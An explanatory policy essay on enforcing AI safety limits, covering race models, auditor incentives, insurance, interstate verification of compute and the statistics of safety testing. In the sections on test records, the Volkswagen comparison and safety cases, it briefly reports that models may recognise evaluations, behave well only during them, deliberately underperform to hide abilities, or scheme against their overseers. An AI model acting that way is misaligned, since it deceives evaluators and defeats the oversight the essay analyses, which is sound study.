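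The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step by which a participant trailed raised the odds of an Unsafe choice by 34% (p = 0.048). Without an adjustment for first-round choices, the increase was 27% and not significant. After a participant's own Unsafe choice, trailing lowered the estimated odds of another. Still, the result is relevant to enforcement because two players who have both just chosen Safe are in a similar position to two companies obeying a safety floor.

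This may be because a player who finished behind in the game never faced the setback, as *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) points out. Anyone who expected to lose could choose Unsafe and earn more in each round without risking anything. A developer with little chance of winning would be in a similar position if its only penalty were losing a share of profits it did not expect to make.

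The experiment did not test a safety floor, fine or inspection, so it cannot show how many trailing developers would obey an enforced rule. It does suggest that if a developer has too little to lose for a larger fine to deter it, the regulator has to make detection more likely or stop the violation before it happens.

### Auditors with a reason to look

The chance of detection depends on auditors, who have their own interests. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would require the largest developers to hire licensed private verifiers, and Connecticut has passed a law creating a pilot scheme with up to five of them. AI Frontiers' *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that under such schemes the developer would typically choose and pay the organisation that certifies it, so a strict verifier could lose customers to a lenient one.

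A government might try to correct this by paying auditors a bounty for every unsafe company they catch. *Both eyes open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) shows how this can fail. In its model, good auditors catch an unsafe company 60% of the time but lose 1 unit of profit by investing in better methods. Poor auditors invest nothing and catch none. Companies can see which kind of auditor they have before they decide how safely to behave.

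If companies behave safely only under a good auditor, a good auditor has no one to catch and collects no bounties. It still has to pay for its methods, so it does better by becoming a poor auditor, and the companies then become unsafe.

Bova and colleagues call the alternative vigilant incentives. The government pays every auditor and takes the money back from any that missed unsafe behaviour. The table shows auditors' profits, calculated from the paper's formulas with a payment of 1.2.

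| What companies do | Good auditor, bounty | Poor auditor, bounty | Good auditor, vigilant | Poor auditor, vigilant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behave safely only under a good auditor | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Always behave safely | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always behave unsafely | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |

Vigilant incentives reward good auditing in the first row, where auditing makes the difference between safe and unsafe companies. According to Bova et al. (2024), in *Both eyes open*, the published version, the payment then has to exceed

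1/(1 − d²),

where d is a poor auditor's chance of catching an unsafe company. When d is zero, any payment above 1 is enough. The second row shows a remaining weakness. If companies have become reliably safe, poor auditors earn more than good ones, and auditing can decay until companies notice. In an industry where every company is unsafe, a good auditor would need a payment of about 2.8 just to match a poor one.

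The scheme also requires the government to find out when an auditor has missed something. Small incidents may reveal this, but if the first evidence is a disaster, reclaiming the auditor's fee will be as useless as fining the developer. Bova et al. also assume that the government can force every company to use an auditor.

Regulators can neglect their work too. *Trust AI Regulation?* (2024) models regulators who may cut corners to save money, and finds that effective regulation cannot take hold if nobody can tell the careful ones from the rest. Journalists could help expose the difference, and *Media and responsible AI governance* (2025) includes them as watchdogs over both developers and regulators. Journalists also have to decide whether an investigation is worth its cost.

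AI Frontiers would instead require developers to buy liability insurance, so that an insurer would lose its own money if it misjudged the risk. Compulsory insurance can also strengthen the incentive to reduce risk, as Shavell's figures show. A person with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm faces an expected liability of only $1,000. If the law makes that person buy $500,000 of cover, a fair premium is $5,000. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point then saves $500 in premiums, compared with $100 in expected liability without insurance.

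This works only if the insurer can see how careful the customer is. Shavell finds that if it cannot, insurance generally weakens the incentive to take care and may be worse than a simple asset requirement. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* reports that insurers currently cannot see which models their customers run or whether the claimed safeguards exist. Insurers also have limited capital, so they could discipline developers over ordinary accidents, but a large enough disaster would bankrupt insurers as well as developers.

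### Agreements between states

No court can fine a state the way a government fines a company, and no regulator can revoke a state's licence. Han and colleagues note that commitments between sovereign parties have proved hard to monitor and enforce in treaties on climate change, timber and fisheries. Compliance then depends mainly on reciprocity. Each state keeps to the limit because the others would abandon the limit if they caught a violation, much as the threat of renewed racing can restrain the firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model. The penalty F is then the value of the cooperation that the violator would lose.

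That penalty disappears if a single race decides everything. Han and colleagues tested a strategy of developing safely at first and then copying the rival's last move. This strategy often sustains cooperation in other repeated games, but it did not make development safer in their race. A rival that was unsafe from the start gained a lead in the first round. The copier could then match the rival's speed but not catch up, so most of its loss came before it could respond.

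Retaliation worked better when it slowed the violator. In the earlier example, where unsafe development is 1.5 times as fast as safe development, players choose safety without sanctions only when the risk is above 78%. That threshold falls to 33%, the point above which safety is better for the group, if a safe player can bring both sides to a standstill by giving up as much speed as it takes from its rival. The punishment can work even if it greatly slows the punisher, but it has to be strong enough to stop the race.

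States have some tools of this kind, such as cutting off a violator's supply of advanced chips. These tools are dangerous because a state could also use them to get ahead. Han and colleagues cite cyberattacks, which would slow a rival whether or not it had broken an agreement. A state that suffered one might reasonably conclude that the race had resumed.

States could also agree on penalties in advance, as developers do in the voluntary commitments that *Understanding Emergent Behaviours in Multi-Agent Systems with Evolutionary Game Theory* (2022) describes. A state that cheats may refuse to accept the penalty, so the agreement would be stronger if the other parties already held something it valued. This could be money in a foreign account, held as a bond, or a continuing supply of chips that the other parties could cut off.

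Each government would still have to enforce the limit on its own companies. A government that hoped to win the race could sign the agreement and then inspect rarely, or set fines too low to matter, without formally breaking the agreement. Other states would therefore need to check both whether it had passed the rule and how well it enforced it.

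## Measuring risk and verifying compliance

A regulator can enforce a limit only on something it can measure. Safety effort is fairly easy to observe, but a company that does the required work can still build a more dangerous system. The rules are meant to reduce the probability of disaster, which is the hardest thing to observe.

### What a regulator can measure

The table ranks five quantities that a rule could use, starting with the easiest to check. The ranking is a rough judgment.

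| Quantity | How well outsiders can check it | How closely it tracks risk |
|---|---|---|
| Safety spending | Well, from company accounts, though a company can relabel other research as safety work | Poorly, because capability can grow at the same time |
| Compute use | Well at large sites, from chips, power and buildings | Loosely, and less as training becomes more efficient |
| Capability | Fairly well, if the company submits its strongest system and the system does its best | Better, but two equally capable systems can differ in safety |
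| Results of safety tests | Less well, because companies can train systems to pass | Closely for common failures, poorly for rare ones |
| Estimated probability of disaster | Hardly at all, because disasters are too rare to compare with the estimate | Exactly, if the estimate is right |

Effort mandates use the first row, pace limits the second and third, and risk caps the last two. A pace limit is therefore easier to check than a risk cap, but it can go out of date. *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) uses a figure of about threefold a year for current improvements in algorithmic efficiency. At that rate, a system that takes nine times the permitted training compute today would fit within a fixed limit in two years. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) adds that a model can gain new abilities without a new training run by using more compute while it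 answers.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a system fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. It gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on p is the value at which such a clean record would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms, and using the fact that ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small, gives

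p ≈ 3/n.

If 300 trials produce no failures, they therefore support an upper bound of 1% on the failure rate. A bound of 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the bound rises to about 4.7 divided by the number of trials, so reaching 1 in 10,000 takes about 47,000 trials. For a target of one failure in a billion runs, *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that testing alone would take roughly three billion runs without a failure.

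Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this kind of reasoning to AI safety tests. AdvBench, a common test, has 520 harmful requests. If a model refuses them all, the upper bound on its failure rate is 0.57%. This result cuts the odds that the true rate is 1% rather than 0.5% about fourteenfold. But someone who initially considered rates of 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 2,000 equally likely would still give the higher rate a 44% chance.

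Skilled attackers can learn more from fewer trials. In Kaur's illustration, a team would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of safe ones, so one failed attack divides the odds that a model is unsafe by nine. But this calculation requires knowing both percentages, and for the rarest dangers there may be no confirmed unsafe models to test the team on.

In these trials, testers count harmful answers, or dangerous actions in a controlled setting. None of these failures is a disaster, so testers have to argue how often such failures would lead to one in the world. They also have to assume that the trials resemble real use. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a rule for when to stop testing, based on an upper bound on the chance of a failure nobody has seen before. The guarantee holds if the test inputs are independent draws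 from a single distribution, but people trying to get around a system's safeguards do not choose their requests that way.

The same test record can also support very different conclusions about use. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) considers a dangerous task that an AI agent must complete in four ordered steps. Testers start the agent ten times at each step, and it fails all 40 trials. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, this record supports, with 97.5% confidence, a risk of at most 1% over 169 attempts at single steps. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the record supports that limit for only 10 attempts. A developer could therefore greatly raise the risk by letting an agent save its work, even if its test results stayed the same.

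### How aviation and nuclear power support their limits

Some regulators set risk limits far too low to confirm by testing. Aircraft, for example, are limited to one catastrophic failure per billion flight-hours. Confirming that an aircraft meets this limit through flying alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or 34 years of nonstop flying by 10,000 aircraft. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), the UK nuclear industry treats a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable.

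Engineers support such figures by measuring how often individual parts fail and calculating how often those failures would combine to cause an accident. Suppose an aircraft can fly with any one of three systems, and each system fails once in 1,000 hours. If the failures are independent, all three fail in the same hour only once in a billion hours. But if one failure in a hundred comes from a cause that disables all three systems, such as a shared design error, they fail together about once in 100,000 hours, a rate 10,000 times the limit.

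AI lacks most of what this method requires. A large model has no separate parts with known failure rates. A second model that monitors the first may have learned from similar data and share its blind spots. Developers keep updating models and connecting them to new tools, so a long record of safe operation may not apply to the current system. Unlike an aircraft part, an AI system may also behave differently when it detects a test.

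Numerical risk limits are hard to verify even for ordinary software. In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) examined several kinds of evidence for extreme reliability, including tests, backup systems and good engineering practice, and found that each had limits as the target became stricter. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes a standard that gives no guidance on some methods of predicting software reliability, on the grounds that their results did not deserve confidence.

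Mathematical proof can replace some of the testing. If a proof rules out failure for all but a millionth of a program's inputs, testers only need to show that the program fails on fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the rest to meet a one-in-a-billion target. That takes about 3,000 clean runs instead of three billion. But a proof needs an exact definition of failure. Programmers can write one for a wrong sum, but nobody has one that covers every action that could lead to an AI disaster.

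British nuclear regulation also requires operators to reduce any risk between the two limits as far as is reasonably practicable. When a safety measure becomes cheaper, it may become practicable and therefore compulsory, so the duty tightens without a new rule. A similar duty for AI would limit risk compensation only if it compared systems of the same capability. Otherwise, a company could use each safety advance to justify a more powerful system and argue that no further reduction in risk was practicable.

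### The same test with riskier systems

Risk compensation can make approved systems more dangerous even if the test stays as accurate as before. Suppose every system has a true risk of either 0.5% or 5%, and a test classifies 90% of each kind correctly. If companies submit 100 systems and half are risky, 45 of the safer systems and 5 of the risky ones pass. Their average risk is

(45 × 0.5% + 5 × 5%)/50 = 0.95%.

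Now suppose companies respond to a safety advance with more ambitious designs, and four in five of the systems they submit are risky. This time 18 of the safer systems and 8 of the risky ones pass, with an average risk of

(18 × 0.5% + 8 × 5%)/26 = 1.9%.

Passing the test now indicates half as much safety as it did before. To bring the average back to 0.95%, the test would have to classify about 97% of systems correctly.

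The test also passes only 26 of 100 submitted systems instead of 50, so the expected number of disasters hardly changes if companies accept the result. But a company with a rejected system has an incentive to adjust it and try again. If each attempt gives a risky system an independent 10% chance of passing, five attempts give it a 41% chance. A regulator should therefore count failed attempts and use new test questions each time.

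A company can also design a product to comply only during testing. Volkswagen sold diesel cars with software that recognised the conditions of an official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by driving cars with portable measuring equipment, and the US Environmental Protection Agency announced the violation in September 2015.

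Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI company might get a similar result by accident. If training rewards good test results, a model could learn to recognise tests and behave well only during them. Kaur notes that models can also underperform on purpose when they detect an evaluation, which would hide dangerous abilities. Measuring behaviour in ordinary use, as the West Virginia researchers did, would help detect frequent failures, but it might not reveal a disastrous one until after it had happened.

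### Safety cases and expert estimates

Because tests cannot settle the question, a risk cap has to rely partly on argument. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable for a stated use. Google DeepMind published one arguing that a model lacked the ability to scheme, meaning to pursue its own aims while deceiving the people in charge of it. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes an outside review of that argument and warns that developers who write their own cases are prone to confirmation bias and have conflicting incentives. The reviewers had only limited contact with the company, so the review shows that outsiders can examine a published argument, but not that they could find evidence the company left out.

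A safety case based on a model's inability to cause harm also doesn't apply to a more capable successor, so a company that uses a safety advance to build one needs a new argument.

Most companies do not state how much risk they would accept. Instead, they usually name a capability level that triggers extra precautions. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) argues that phrases such as "meaningful uplift", when applied to help with biological weapons, are too vague to enforce consistently. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company 0% for both partly and fully quantifying its risk tolerance.

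Many organisations instead consider marginal risk, the amount a system adds to some baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that developers choose different baselines. Their choice could let risk grow without anyone breaking the rule. If each company compares its new system with those its rivals have already released, ten releases that each add half a percentage point raise the risk by five points, even though each increase looks small.

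A numerical risk estimate needs expert judgment where there are no accident records. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) recommends Bayesian methods, which start from experts' probabilities and update them as test results arrive. This approach is sensible, but test results change the estimate very little when the danger is rare. Two assessors who start with very different probabilities will still disagree widely after testing, and a regulator cannot tell from the results which of them is right.

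Experts' risk estimates differ a lot. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) asked experts how much AI would help attackers. They disagreed more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. The study also scored each expert on whether they gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group's. The scores ran from 0.08 to 0.8, with an average of 0.38, so some experts had little sense of when they differed from the group. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gathered estimates of harm over five years from 272 experts. Such a survey can inform national policy, but a risk cap needs an estimate for a company's specific system.

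How a regulator combines the estimates can also decide whether a system passes. Suppose three assessors put a system's risk at 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The ordinary average is 3.7%, which exceeds a 1% cap. The geometric mean, the cube root of the three figures multiplied together, is 1%, so the system passes. The fixed weights in the AI Futures Project's proposed cap would at least stop a company from choosing a favourable formula, but they would not make the average correct.

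### Checking limits between countries

Countries are more likely to agree on quantities they can check, which usually means compute. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) gives inspectors two tasks, which are to confirm that declared data centres are doing what their owners say and to make sure that nobody is using hidden ones. Evidence could come from six sources: security features inside chips, devices that read the traffic between chips, sensors that measure power use, whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence.

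The last three could begin with little preparation. It will probably be possible to evade the technical methods until much more research is done. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says that most of the methods it covers need years of development, but that many agreements could be verified sooner if the monitored countries took part. According to *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), inspectors could check AI development in data centres within a few years if governments made a serious effort. Cost looks like a smaller obstacle. A rough calculation in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) puts the direct cost of inspecting advanced AI chips at or below that of inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency.

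Finding hidden chips is harder. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, conclude that satellites can reliably find a data centre with the equivalent of at least 10,000 H100s, a type of advanced AI chip, if nobody tries to conceal it. Such a site uses about 10 megawatts and needs large cooling plants. A site with 1,000 chips has cooling equipment like a hospital's, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container. Even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips could escape detection if deliberately concealed. Researchers have traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million advanced chips to an owner, and Koopmanschap and Barten think about a million would remain unaccounted for after further tracing.

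New chips are easier to track than existing ones because only a few companies make the chips and the machines that produce them. An agreement that began early would therefore leave fewer untracked chips to find.

Parshall looks for small hidden sites through the electricity grid. A site with 16 H100s uses about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. That steady demand is easy to spot if the site has its own meter. A developer could hide the site inside a business that uses at least five times as much power, and the United States has about 235,000 suitable places. But a training run of 10²⁶ arithmetic operations would need about 131 such sites to finish within two years, and an inspector would have to find only one of them.

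By the rule of three, if random inspections would find three sites on average, the chance of missing them all is about 5%. Parshall calculates that reaching this average takes 2,649 inspections a year for two years. For comparison, US workplace-safety inspectors make about 30,000 visits a year. If small sites can also hide inside much larger hosts, the number rises to 6,748. A training run a tenth as large needs only 13 sites, and finding one takes about 24,000 inspections a year even if they cannot hide inside the larger hosts.

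These figures assume that inspections always detect an existing site, that the grid data have not been falsified and that the site has no power supply of its own. They suit a government searching for a private company's site better than one searching another state's territory. A state could also hide sites elsewhere, such as underwater, though according to *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026), underwater sites are practical only under demanding conditions, mainly because the equipment needs so much manual maintenance.

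Daley doubts that better instruments will settle what counts as adequate inspection. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each government based its number on how much doubt it could tolerate and how much spying it would allow, rather than on seismology. The treaty they signed later that year left out underground tests. AI inspections present the same difficulty, because a data centre may hold military work and trade secrets beside the activity an inspector needs to see. A country that fears spying will restrict access, which leaves its rival with more doubt and a reason to demand more access.

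Even perfect verification of a compute limit would confirm only that countries had obeyed it. Baker and colleagues stress that someone must separately work out whether the limit reduces the danger.

### How quickly inspectors must find a violation

Finding a violation helps only if there is still time to respond. Gan's *Agreements Have a Clock* calculates how much monitoring would keep two countries to a joint pause in capability research. In his example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both keep to the pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that advances secretly gets 3.2 if its rival does not find out in time, and otherwise the race resumes. If q is the chance of timely discovery, complying is at least as good as cheating when

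1.0q + 3.2(1 − q) ≤ 2.5, or q ≥ 32%.

The required chance of discovery is low because a cheat stands to gain 0.7 and lose 1.5. At the start of the pause, the trailing country would need 12 months to catch up, so monitors need about a 3% chance of discovering a violation each month. At that rate, finding one would take 31 months on average.

Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret programme that starts later catches up faster. It needs 8.6 months if it starts after one year of the pause and 5.7 months if it starts after two. Monitoring must therefore become more intensive to keep the chance of timely discovery at 32%. In the main example, its cost exceeds the 1.5 that each country gains from cooperating once the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months.

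| Assumption | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| Main example | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | The agreement never starts |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same verified safety research | 25.5 |

Gan chose the payoffs and costs for illustration, so the dates are not predictions. By his standard, though, Parshall's inspections would be more than enough if they worked abroad. A rate that gives a 95% chance of discovery within two years gives about a 78% chance within 12 months and 58% within 6.9 months.

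A country may cheat even when cheating is unprofitable, and with a 32% chance of discovery, it would succeed 68% of the time. Cutting its chance of success to 5% would take a discovery rate of about 25% a month at the start, at more than four times the cost that either country would accept in the example.

Cheaper safety can also weaken such an agreement. In Gan's scenario where full-speed development carries a 75% risk, the agreement can hold from about month 6 to month 10. Before month 6, racing is so dangerous that the leader would not resume it even after catching the other country cheating. At a 25% risk, the agreement can hold only for the first few days, because a less dangerous race gives countries less reason to pay for inspections. The shared safety research in the table has the opposite effect because it reduces risk only while both countries comply.

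### When disclosing capabilities lowers risk

Inspections can reveal how capable each side's systems are, which may change how hard the two sides compete. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, study this with a two-state version of Armstrong and colleagues' race. They add luck, so the state with the better performance does not always win. Its chance of winning is

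1/(1 + e^(−m × lead)),

where the lead is the difference in performance and m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when m = 1 and a 95% chance when m = 6.

Disclosing capabilities makes states compete less when their capabilities are far apart and harder when they are close. Both effects are easiest to see when m is infinite, so that luck plays no part. With enmity at 1 and capabilities ranging from 0 to 2, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give each state a safety level of half its own capability if capabilities are private. If capabilities are public, the leader's safety level equals its lead, up to a maximum of 1. The table shows the resulting risks.

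| Capabilities of the two states | Risk if private | Risk if public |
|---|---|---|
| 1.9 and 1.8 | 5% | 90% |
| 1.0 and 0 | 50% | 0% |
| Average over all pairs | 33% | 42% |

Here disclosure makes the race more dangerous on average, because close rivals cut safety so much. When luck matters more, cutting safety adds less to the chance of winning. With enmity at 1, two states that know they are equally capable choose a safety level of 2/m, capped at 1, which is 10% when m = 20, 33% when m = 6, and 100% when m is 2 or less. In an example from Emery-Xu and colleagues, public information is riskier than private information when m is above about 6 and safer below that. When states do not know even their own capabilities, the race is never riskier than when each privately knows its own.

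Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, the Soviet Union boasted about its long-range missiles but kept the true number secret. American officials believed they were far behind, so the United States built quickly. By 1961, it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. Accurate information would probably have slowed that race. Information had the opposite effect in 1957, when the launch of Sputnik showed the Americans that a close rival was ahead and they hurried to launch their own satellite. These cases fit the model but do not test it, because they were chosen to illustrate it.

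Whether AI companies and governments should publish their capabilities depends on how much a small lead is worth. If the first developer to automate AI research could gain a lasting advantage, the race would be highly decisive, and publishing capabilities could lead close rivals to cut back on safety. Publication is more likely to help if several developers can prosper at the same time. It would also shorten the deployment lag, which makes pacing harder to sustain in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

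A binding safety floor makes disclosure less dangerous, as it did in the five-team race, because close rivals cannot cut safety below the floor. Until a limit is in force, inspectors could keep each side's capabilities confidential and report only whether it had complied. Daley calls for monitoring that separates these two kinds of information, but doubts that anyone has shown it would work against a determined state.
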